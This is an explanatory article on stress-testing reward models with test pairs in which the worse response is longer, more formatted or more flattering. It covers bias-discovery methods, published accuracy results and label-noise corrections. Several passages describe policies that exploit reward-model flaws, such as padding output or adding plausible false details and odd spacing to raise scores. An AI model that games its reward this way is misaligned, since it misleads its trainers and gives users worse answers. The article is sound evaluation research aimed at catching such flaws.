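# Building test sets that reverse training correlations to stress reward models before deployment

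## Reward models and the correlations that ordinary test sets miss

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use these numbers to train language models to give answers people prefer, because people cannot judge every response that training generates. However, a reward model learns from a limited collection of human choices, in which the better responses often share features that did not make them better, such as greater length, more bullet points or warmer agreement with the user. A confounder-reversed test set collects cases in which the worse response has more of such a feature, so developers can check whether a reward model's scores follow the feature or the quality before they train anything against those scores.

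Bad text that scores well is an old problem. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) recalls that researchers once trained text generators against formulas that counted the words an output shared with a reference text, and the generators produced clumsy sentences that scored well. Models trained on human preferences later replaced those formulas, but the problem remained.

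### Training and use

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt and two responses, one of which carries a label as the better. The label may come from a human annotator, from another model or from a stand-in such as upvotes on a website. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the better response, y⁻ for the worse one and r(x, y) for the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

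P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin, m. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88 and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over n pairs:

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(mᵢ)

A pair with a margin of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum, and a pair with a margin of −2 adds 2.13. The formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A single score therefore means little by itself. The formula also contains no information about why the better response was better, so a model can lower the loss by using any property that helps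 to predict the label.

Developers use a finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores are the training signal for the language model itself. The usual objective is to maximise the expected score minus a penalty, λ · KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the policy (the language model in training), π₀ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used one reward model in both ways, first to pick among responses and then to train small policies.

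Developers ordinarily check a reward model by measuring its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the better response higher. They usually compute it on held-out pairs from the same collection as the training pairs.

### Aligned and reversed pairs

Here, a confounder is a feature that correlates with the preference label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to measure. (Statisticians use the term more narrowly, for a common cause of two variables.) In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, on which many leading open reward models were trained. When only one response used list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

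Preference labels also tend to favor longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that always picking the longer response would match the label in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs in three preference datasets. The association persists in *RSI Arena* (2026), where people voted on the answers of ten language models. A model's median answer length correlated with its human rating at 0.78, and at 0.72 after a statistical correction for style.

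Take a pair in which the two responses differ on the feature. Crossing the label with the feature gives four possibilities:

| | Response 1 has more of the feature | Response 2 has more of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 is better | aligned | reversed |
| Response 2 is better | reversed | aligned |

In an aligned pair the confounder favours the better response, as it usually does in training, and in a reversed pair it favours the worse one. A group is a subset of test pairs defined by the label and the confounder together, which give four combinations. A reward model of this type scores each response separately, so the order of presentation makes no difference and the four combinations reduce to two groups, aligned and reversed. Pairs whose responses match on the confounding feature belong to neither group. Among the Skywork pairs that differed in structure, roughly two thirds were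 aligned and one third reversed.

### Why a held-out sample misses the problem

Suppose that 80% of the pairs in a collection are aligned for length and 20% are reversed, and that two reward models are tested on 1,000 held-out pairs.

| | Accuracy on 800 aligned pairs | Accuracy on 200 reversed pairs | Errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 35% | 40 + 130 = 170 | 83% |
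| Model B | 83% | 83% | 136 + 34 = 170 | 83% |

Models A and B have the same overall accuracy, but model A gets most reversed pairs wrong, while model B is equally accurate whether the better response is longer or shorter. If a share p of the pairs is aligned, overall accuracy is p times the aligned accuracy plus (1 − p) times the reversed accuracy, so different combinations of the two can produce the same overall score. In this collection, a model that scores 83% overall could have a reversed accuracy anywhere from 15% to 100%.

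A larger held-out sample from the same collection would contain the same four-to-one mixture, so it would only make the 83% estimate more precise. On a test with equal numbers of aligned and reversed pairs, model A would fall to 65% and model B would stay at 83%.

Training can easily produce something like model A. A reward model that could detect only length would minimize its loss on this collection by giving the longer response a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, which would reduce the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50. A model trained on this collection will therefore learn to use length unless other evidence in the responses already accounts for the labels.

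Real reward models give results close to those of the invented one. RM-Bench is a public benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect responses in several styles. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), in the Easy split the correct response is the more detailed or more heavily formatted one, and in the Hard split the incorrect response is. Easy pairs are therefore aligned, and Hard pairs are reversed. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on top of the language model Qwen3-4B with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. It scored 91.3% on Easy and 41.3% on Hard. They also report that an older public model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 92.5% on the general benchmark RewardBench but only 46.6% on RM-Bench Hard, so a developer who looked only at RewardBench would have seen little sign of this weakness.

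Eisenstein and colleagues give broader evidence that near-equal accuracy on held-out pairs is only a weak sign that reward models will behave similarly in use. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. On summarisation and helpful dialogue, held-out accuracies within each set of 25 had a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. This does not show that length or any other named feature caused the disagreement.

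### A precedent in language understanding

Researchers found the same fault some years earlier in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using word overlap as a shortcut. In MNLI, the standard training set, they counted the examples in which every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. The hypothesis was entailed in 2,158 of these and not entailed in 261.

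The HANS test set contains 30,000 examples built from sentence templates. Half support the shortcut of assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words, and half contradict it. For instance, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", though every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. All four models tested scored well on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, they were nearly always right where the shortcut gave the correct answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it did not, against a chance level of 50%.

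*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) tested RoBERTa-large, which is stronger than those earlier models, on sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. The model classified 93.6% of the naturally occurring pairs in MNLI correctly, but only 56.2% of those in HANS. HANS relies on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives and adverbs of probability, so unfamiliar grammar, rather than the shortcut, may explain part of the drop. Unfamiliar inputs could also lower a reward model's score on reversed pairs if those pairs differ from ordinary ones in more than the direction of the confounder.

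### What optimisation does to the error

A natural language inference model that relies on word overlap makes mistakes as often as misleading sentences appear in its input. The same kind of flaw is worse in a reward model, because its users seek out the responses it scores highly, including those it overrates.

Suppose one in five of a policy's responses is padded with needless text, and the reward model scores every padded response above every unpadded one. Best-of-N selection then returns an unpadded response only if all N candidates are unpadded, so the share of padded output is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 20% with one sample, 59% with four and 97% with sixteen.

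Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general version. Let g be 1 if a response has some attribute and 0 if it does not, and let U be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than this one. Best-of-N changes the frequency of the attribute by exactly

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

As N grows, the power N − 1 shifts nearly all the weight to the top of the score range. The attribute's frequency among the highest-scoring responses therefore matters most, and an average over held-out pairs barely measures it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar effect in their analysis, with weights that grow exponentially in the score.

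Optimisation also changes the mix of cases the reward model has to judge. In human-written or lightly filtered data, long answers are often long because they contain more. A policy under training can add words without adding content, and it will increasingly do so if the extra words alone raise the score. Reversed cases that made up a fifth of the original collection can then become common. A weak correlation may be enough to start this. In one dataset studied by Singhal and colleagues, the longer answer was the preferred one in only 55.7% of comparisons, yet reinforcement learning raised average output length from 100 to 230 tokens.

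Optimising against a flawed reward model can improve true reward at first, which can hide the flaw for a while. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges so that they could track its score alongside the flawed model's. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias summarise the result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), true reward at first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalls or falls past some point.

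### Irrelevant and partly informative features

So far length has served as the example of a confounder, but it is not simply noise. Joshi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature that people tend to call "spurious". Changing the director's name in a film review does not change the review's sentiment label. The word "not" does not determine the label by itself, but readers often need it to work out the label. They describe this difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it would produce the label. A director's name is low on both, while "not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency.

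Length is at least partly informative. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, as Singhal and colleagues concede, and a one-line answer may leave out a necessary step. It would therefore be too strict to require that the score stay the same whenever length changes, as it should for an irrelevant feature. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) sets a more workable target, which is that length should cause no difference in reward when correctness is held fixed, so that verbosity alone never puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one.

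Their results show that developers can miss this target in either direction. They had a language model lengthen correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model scored the lengthened answers above incorrect ones far more often than it did the concise answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, instead penalised correct answers for being long.

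A test made only of length-reversed pairs would not catch that overcorrection, because the rule "always choose the shorter response" gets every such pair right. The same rule gets every aligned pair wrong, so the test needs both groups, with a separate accuracy for each. Reporting worst-group accuracy, the lower of the two, is one way to keep a strong result on one group from hiding a weak result on the other. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that these features also correlate with one another, not only with quality. A pair reversed for length may still be aligned for confidence or formatting, and a reward model can get it right by relying on those.

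## Finding which features to reverse

A reversed test set can cover only a handful of features, so developers need to choose them before writing any pairs. Published results give a starting list. Fein and colleagues found that five strong reward models still had biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as two less familiar biases involving the style of particular language models and the order of answers. Because such lists describe other people's models and data, developers should also measure the features in their own training pairs, search for features that no list contains, and decide whether each one should affect the score.

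### Measuring the training data

For a feature that a response either has or lacks, a contingency table sorts the preference pairs into four cells. Here is an invented example for 2,500 pairs:

| | Rejected response has a list | Rejected response has no list |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response has a list | 700 | 393 |
| Chosen response has no list | 207 | 1,200 |

Only pairs in which exactly one response has a list can show whether annotators prefer lists, because in the other pairs the responses don't differ on that feature. Suppose there are 600 such pairs, and annotators chose the response with the list in 393 (65.5%) and the one without in 207. I made up these counts to match the rate for structured responses in the Skywork pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues analysed.

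The reliability of such a percentage depends on the number of informative pairs. With 600, the margin of error is about four points, so 65.5% is clearly above an even split and the 54.4% for jargon is only just above it. A developer needs about 500 informative pairs to tell 54.4% from 50%, and finding that many for a rare feature may mean labelling many thousands of pairs.

Some features are easy to label. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks. Bharadwaj and colleagues prompted a language model to label each response for lists, jargon and vagueness. For lists, they also had it check whether the user had requested one, which is worth copying because the value of a list depends on the request. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that a leading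 reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mixture of prompts. A single table for the whole collection could miss such a preference.

Tables also show only one feature at a time, although features can be correlated, as when longer answers tend to contain more lists. A logistic regression of the label on the differences in all the features can partly separate their effects, but it can't separate the effects of two features that nearly always occur together.

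Bharadwaj and colleagues went on to compare the training data with the behaviour of reward models trained on it. They took the difference in a feature between two responses and correlated it with three sets of choices:

- human labels in the Skywork training pairs
- human choices on new pairs in which a language model had exaggerated one feature
- reward models' choices on those same new pairs

On the new pairs, the correlation across five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. The reward models tended to prefer the exaggerated versions, which people slightly disfavoured. The gap between the two numbers indicates a problem, because a reward model's preference for a feature does no harm when people share that preference.

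Human labels in the training pairs also correlated positively with structure and jargon, so the reward models could have learned to favour both from the data. Their preference for length is harder to explain this way. Length had about the same correlation with human choices in the training pairs as in the new ones, where people picked the longer version only 33.7% of the time, so the training labels probably favoured shorter versions too. Yet the reward models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time. Some of that preference may have come from the language models underlying the reward models, in which case it can't be found by examining the preference pairs.

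### Searching for features nobody listed

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured what a reward model rewards before and after it learns from a given dataset. They distinguish target features, which developers want the model to learn, from spoiler features, which it may pick up by accident. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 160,800 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, for two target features and 17 spoiler features. The researchers then fitted a regression to the reward scores:

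r(t) = α + Σ βₖ fₖ(t) + ε

Here fₖ(t) is 1 if text t has feature k and 0 otherwise, α accounts for differences between prompts, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient βₖ, called the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model still scored eloquent responses higher after this training, but it had acquired that preference from earlier data. A developer who fine-tunes an existing reward model should therefore run this regression on the starting model too.

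The trained model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, but some of these may not be reward model errors. Where the model disagreed with the human choice both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the model agreed both times. Either some human labels are wrong or the two models share a mistake, so someone should reread such pairs before using them as evidence of a confounder.

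SEAL can measure only the features someone has listed. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to find spoiler features, and that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) needs no such list. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each text with a small number of active features, to find the features that predict people's choices. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that five to ten plain-language concepts, such as the use of several paragraphs with headers, account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets.

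The method also distinguishes between the preferences that can be measured from a dataset and those its annotators express. For instance, if paired responses rarely differ in tone, the data contain almost no evidence about tone, and the reward model's reaction to tone will depend on what the model learned elsewhere.

To find preferences of that sort, a developer has to examine the model's own mistakes. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated this for LLM judges, which are language models prompted to choose between two answers. Their loop has four stages:

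1. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse response in each pair to display a bias drawn at random from a library, which starts with seven known biases. The answer itself should stay wrong.
2. The judge picks a response and explains its choice. When it picks wrongly, the loop asks it to explain its reasoning further.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases it finds in them and merges duplicates.
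4. The teacher applies each new candidate to the worse responses in JudgeBench, a test set with objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate joins the library and the loop runs again, for up to four rounds.

The loop confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges, and the rewritten responses raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points. The biases included preferences for novel information and for answers that match a source word for word.

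The lists need checking before anyone builds pairs from them. A candidate passes if it raises the error rate at all, so some will pass by chance. Added length may also raise the error rate. On RewardBench, rewriting raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, and cutting the rewritten responses back to roughly their original length lowered it to 27.9%. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause because the error rate stayed above its starting point, but most of the increase disappeared. Truncation may also have removed the biased passages themselves, so the experiment does not show how much length contributed.

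The resulting list of biases is also incomplete. When Lai and colleagues ran one round on RM-Bench with a Mistral judge, a quarter of the data yielded 12 biases and the full set yielded 27.

BiasScope depends on the judge's explanations, which a reward model that returns only a number cannot provide. Wang and colleagues instead show a language model several responses with their rewards and ask which features the high-scoring ones share. Other models then rewrite responses to add or remove each candidate feature. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but a strong LLM judge picks the version with the feature less than half the time. The search keeps the best candidates, generates variations on them and repeats.

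For Skywork-V2-8B, this produced 17 candidates, of which 10 held up on unseen prompts. One line of search began with spelling mistakes, which the reward model penalised, and led to triple spaces between words, which it rewarded. Another began with invented quotations and led to plausible false details more generally. Adding such details to answers about fictitious events raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, although the judge chose those versions only 15.6% of the time.

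As that example suggests, the search may return a special case of a wider bias, so Wang and colleagues recommend reading the pairs by hand. The method will also miss any bias that the judge and the reward model share. The search can be small, though. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used a related approach to identify six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language, from just 50 response pairs.

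REFORM, the method of Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, needs no description of the feature at all, because the reward model itself guides the search for responses it scores wrongly. To find bad responses with high scores, they first train a policy on preference data with the labels flipped, so that it tends to write bad responses. Call this policy π⁻. At each step the method takes the policy's most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks the token v that maximises

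r(x, y + v) + α · log π⁻(v | x, y)

where x is the prompt and y is the text so far. The first term pushes the reward up, the second keeps the text fluent, and α sets the balance between them. The finished response counts as a failure if it scores above the better response in the original pair. To find good responses with low scores, the method starts from a policy trained on the correct labels and steers the reward down.

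Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. REFORM found underrated good responses more effectively than random edits or prompts built around known attributes, but only roughly matched those methods at finding overrated bad responses. This limits its value for stress-testing reward models, because a policy learns to produce the responses its reward model overrates. The failures it found seem to reflect real weaknesses, because retraining with corrected versions made reward models more robust, on average, to padding, repetition and misspelling.

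Pathmanathan and Huang point out that REFORM returns examples of failures without explaining them. A developer still has to confirm that each supposedly bad response is bad, label the failures for candidate features, and check which features are more common in the failures than in ordinary responses.

### Deciding whether a feature should count

A feature may predict preferences because it tracks quality. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that chosen responses in HH-RLHF averaged only 16 characters more than rejected ones, 956 against 940. Adding length as an input to the paper's text-based reward model still raised its pairwise accuracy from 72% to 75%. Length therefore helps predict annotators' choices, but this does not establish whether the longer answers were better or the annotators merely liked length.

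A carelessly built test can count a correct preference as an error. To illustrate length bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues give a one-sentence answer on the benefits of exercise and a wordier version. The wordier version is padded, but it also names suitable activities and recommends at least 30 minutes a day. A reward model that scores it higher might be responding to the padding or to the advice.

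Developers need a standard for how the reward model should treat the feature. Under the strictest standard, two responses that differ only in the feature should each win half the time. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, applied this standard to statements of identity. They put "I am a woman." in front of one copy of an answer and left the other copy unchanged. A reward model trained on questions from a legal advice forum picked the copy with the added sentence about 99% of the time.

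A win rate between otherwise identical answers does not show how large the difference in score is, or whether it could outweigh a difference in quality. Kumar and colleagues therefore added the sentence to only one response in ordinary preference pairs. Accuracy fell from 79% to 61% when the worse response had the sentence (reversed pairs) and rose to 88% when the better response had it (aligned pairs).

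A reward model's score should not depend at all on features with no bearing on quality, such as stated identity or triple spacing. For length, Fein and colleagues set a better standard, which is that the score should not depend on length when correctness is held fixed. But this requires answers that someone can check, and even among correct answers, the longer explanation may serve a beginner better.

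For open-ended tasks, the remaining option is agreement with human judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to compare the same rewritten pairs as the reward models, and the choice of standard changes which features look like problems:

| Exaggerated feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Distance from 50% | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 10.1 points | 26.4 points |
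| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 2.5 points | 26.6 points |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 39.5 points | near zero |

Structure is a worse problem than length, and jargon is barely a problem, if the reward model should be totally indifferent to all three. If the model should match people's choices instead, structure is fine and jargon is as serious as length.

The human figures are uncertain. Removing ties and split votes left 89 length pairs, which gives a margin of error of about ten points. Similar percentages can also hide disagreement over individual pairs. Reward models chose sycophantic responses about as often as people did but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, so a developer should compare the choices pair by pair. Human judges may also fall for flattery or false confidence, as the original annotators did, so correctness is the safer standard for those features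 where the facts can be checked.

Judging a feature by the wrong standard can lead developers to make the wrong repair. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to reject structured responses, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The samples were small, so the rise could be chance. But the models had already chosen structured responses about as often as people did, and the training pushed them below that rate, which could explain the rise. Developers should settle the standard for each feature before building pairs, since it determines which response they will label as worse.

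### Ranking the candidates

There will usually be more candidates than a team can afford to test. Liu and colleagues offer a partial precedent in BiasReducer, which ranks attributes by their influence on reward scores for each new dataset and corrects the relevant ones. For a test meant to guide training, influence on the score is not enough, because it leaves out what the policy will do and how much it matters. A simple rule is to grade each feature from 1 to 3 on three quantities and multiply the grades:

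- **Strength** is how closely the feature goes with the preferred response in training. The contingency table supplies this. If a reward model already exists and favours the feature more than the data would suggest, its behaviour should set the grade.
- **Ease** is how readily the policy can produce the feature. Developers can estimate it by sampling responses from the starting policy and counting.
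- **Harm** is how bad the result would be for users if the feature became common.

The grades below are illustrative, for a general-purpose assistant, and draw on the findings above:

| Feature | Strength | Ease | Harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible false details | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Unneeded lists | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Unneeded jargon | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Triple spacing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

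Ease depends on how the reward model will be used. If one response in a thousand has triple spacing, it will appear among the candidates for fewer than 2% of prompts in best-of-16 selection. In a reinforcement learning run that samples a million responses, it will appear about a thousand times, and each high score makes it more likely to recur. The same feature could therefore get an ease rating of 1 for best-of-N and 2 for reinforcement learning.

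The product is only a rule of thumb, and the team should not drop a feature that could do serious harm just because its grade for strength is low. Singhal and colleagues saw output length grow despite only a weak correlation in the preference data. Lamparth and colleagues warn that optimisation pressure can shift to a correlated feature once developers repair the first, so it also helps to note which other features go with each one on the final list. If length is on the list, the team should record formatting and expressed confidence for every length pair.

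## Selecting reversed pairs from existing human preferences

The easiest way to build a reversed test set is to select pairs from data that people have already labelled. In any large collection of preference pairs, annotators sometimes chose the response without the feature that preferred responses usually have. A short program can find those pairs, so nobody has to write new text. The responses also come from ordinary use of language models, so a reward model is unlikely to fail just because the examples are unfamiliar, as may have happened with HANS. But the developer has to trust the labels, and wrong labels tend to be concentrated among the reversed pairs.

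### Arena-StyleConflict

Liu and colleagues built a test of this kind, Arena-StyleConflict, to evaluate BiasReducer. Their source was a release of about 140,000 votes from LMArena (2025), a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two language models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both bad". The records already include token counts, Markdown counts and a flag for code, so the filtering needs little new labelling. It has four steps:

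1. Keep English, single-turn conversations without code in which the voter chose one of the two responses.
2. Keep the pairs in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and uses at least as much Markdown formatting.
3. Keep the pairs in which the voter chose the other, shorter response.
4. Draw 1,000 of these pairs by a deterministic rule.

The Markdown condition in step 2 stops a reward model from getting a pair right by favouring the more heavily formatted response. However, it allows pairs with equal formatting, so every pair is reversed for length but only some are reversed for formatting. A low score could come from a preference for either length or formatting.

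A higher length threshold gives clearer contrasts but fewer pairs. *BA-DPO* (2026) used a ratio of 1.5 on MultiPref, another collection of human preferences, and 58.7% of the judgements met it. Accepting any difference in word count would have included 99.5% of them, many from pairs of nearly equal length.

Liu and colleagues scored five public reward models before editing them. The table also gives the models' accuracy on the chat questions in RM-Bench Hard, where the incorrect response is the more elaborate one.

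| Reward model | Arena-StyleConflict | RM-Bench Hard, chat |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 16.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 31.5% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 34.1% | 30.5% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 36.2% | 32.6% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 50.7% | 19.1% |
| Mean | 32.8% | 26.0% |

Choosing at random would score about 50% on any set of pairs. Four of the five models did worse, usually giving the higher score to the longer response, which the voter had rejected. RM-Mistral-7B did so on 797 of the 1,000 pairs. Step 3 removed every pair in which favouring length would have given the right answer, so this result doesn't make the model worse than chance at judging responses in general.

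Wrong votes could also have lowered these scores. The RM-Bench results suggest they aren't the main explanation, since RM-Bench labels depend on correctness rather than votes and the mean there is even lower. InternLM2-7B-Reward, the exception, did best on one test and second worst on the other, so a developer shouldn't treat the two tests as interchangeable.

### Splitting a test set by length

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used a simpler selection. They split a test set of about 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF by whether the chosen or the rejected response was longer. The chosen response was longer in 58% of pairs. They set no minimum length ratio, so a pair whose responses differ by one token counts as much as a pair in which one response is three times as long as the other.

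The FiMi-RM paper compared an ordinary reward model with three corrected ones. One uses a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount of reward per unit of length. ODIN trains separate output heads for length and quality. FiMi-RM, the paper's own method, fits a curve that predicts reward from length alone, then trains the reward model to predict the labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that curve.

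| Base model and method | All pairs | Aligned (chosen longer) | Reversed (rejected longer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
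| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM cuts the accuracy gap between the two groups from 33 points to 3 on Gemma2-9B, but overall accuracy barely changes for any base model. Zhao and colleagues argue that the fall in aligned accuracy is not a loss of ability, because a model that ranked responses purely by length would score 100% on that group. This is a fair explanation for some of the fall. But they also concede that people often have good reason to prefer thorough explanations to brief ones, so the longer answer may have been better in some of the aligned pairs that FiMi-RM now gets wrong.

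### Why wrong labels collect in the reversed group

Suppose that people truly prefer the longer response in 70% of pairs and that 15% of the labels are wrong at random. Among 1,000 pairs, the labels would come out like this:

| | Label favours the longer response (aligned) | Label favours the shorter response (reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response truly preferred (700) | 595 | 105 |
| Shorter response truly preferred (300) | 45 | 255 |
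| Total | 640 | 360 |
| Share mislabelled | 7% | 29% |
| Score of a perfect reward model | 93% | 71% |

Labeling errors are equally likely on every pair, but the longer response is better in most pairs, so more errors move pairs into the reversed group than out of it. That group is also smaller, so errors make up a larger share of it. A perfect reward model would score 22 points lower on the reversed group than on the aligned one, and a developer could easily mistake this gap for length bias.

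If s is the share of pairs in which the longer response is truly preferred and e is the error rate, the mislabelled share of the reversed group is

s·e / (s·e + (1 − s)(1 − e))

This share rises with s, so the reversed groups are least reliable for the features that most need testing. *BA-DPO* reports odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of a markedly longer response in MultiPref. If labels favoured the longer response at that rate and 15% of them were wrong at random, 46% of the reversed group would be mislabelled, and a perfect reward model would score only 54% on it.

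Relabelling has revealed something similar in real votes. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), two graduate students rejudged 160 contests in which GPT-4-Turbo had faced a weaker model on an earlier version of the LMArena site. Website users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of contests, while the students preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%. Random errors would have this effect because they inflate the rarer outcome, here a win for the weaker model.

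An error rate of 15% is plausible for data like these. The students agreed with the website votes 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the 5 to 10 point difference between these rates to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. It attributes most of the disagreement between the students to prompts with no single right answer.

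People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If each judgement independently departs from a person's settled preference with probability e, two judgements agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 68% agreement implies an error rate of 20%. Agreement was 73.9% for responses that participants had first called "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better", which imply error rates of 15% and 29%. The samples are small, so the difference between these two groups could be due to chance.

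Some published estimates are much higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in HH-RLHF at 39%. If those errors were random, no reward model could average above 61% on held-out HH-RLHF pairs, but all eight models in Zhao and colleagues' table did. Either there are fewer errors or a reward model can predict some of them. The second explanation is probably at least partly true, since the same paper notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

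Errors may also favour longer responses. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the clinical answers people preferred were systematically longer, even when they were no better on safety. Votes like these add wrong labels to the aligned group rather than the reversed group. If 90 of the 150 errors in the example above favoured the longer response, rather than 45, the mislabelled share would still be higher in the reversed group (22%) than in the aligned group (12%), but by a smaller margin.

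With an estimate of the error rate, a developer can correct the scores. A mislabelled reversed pair is really an aligned pair, and the reward model gets credit for it only when it makes a mistake. Let R and A be the reward model's accuracies against correct labels on truly reversed and truly aligned pairs, and let m_R and m_A be the mislabelled shares of the two groups. Then:

observed reversed accuracy = (1 − m_R)·R + m_R·(1 − A)

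observed aligned accuracy = (1 − m_A)·A + m_A·(1 − R)

Solving these equations for R and A requires scores on both groups. It also assumes that mislabelled pairs are no harder than the rest, which is probably too generous. If 15% of the labels in the HH-RLHF split were wrong at random, m_R would be 22% and m_A would be 10%, and the corrected figures would be:

| Base model and method | Aligned, corrected | Reversed, corrected |
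|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 86% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 79% | 78% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 85% | 57% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 74% | 78% |

The ordinary models would still have a clear length bias, though a smaller one than the raw scores suggest. FiMi-RM would have almost no length bias on Qwen2.5-7B and a slight bias towards short responses on Gemma2-9B, even though its raw scores on Gemma2-9B are the closest to equal. Equal raw accuracy on the two groups is therefore the wrong target when labels contain errors.

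### Making the selection more reliable

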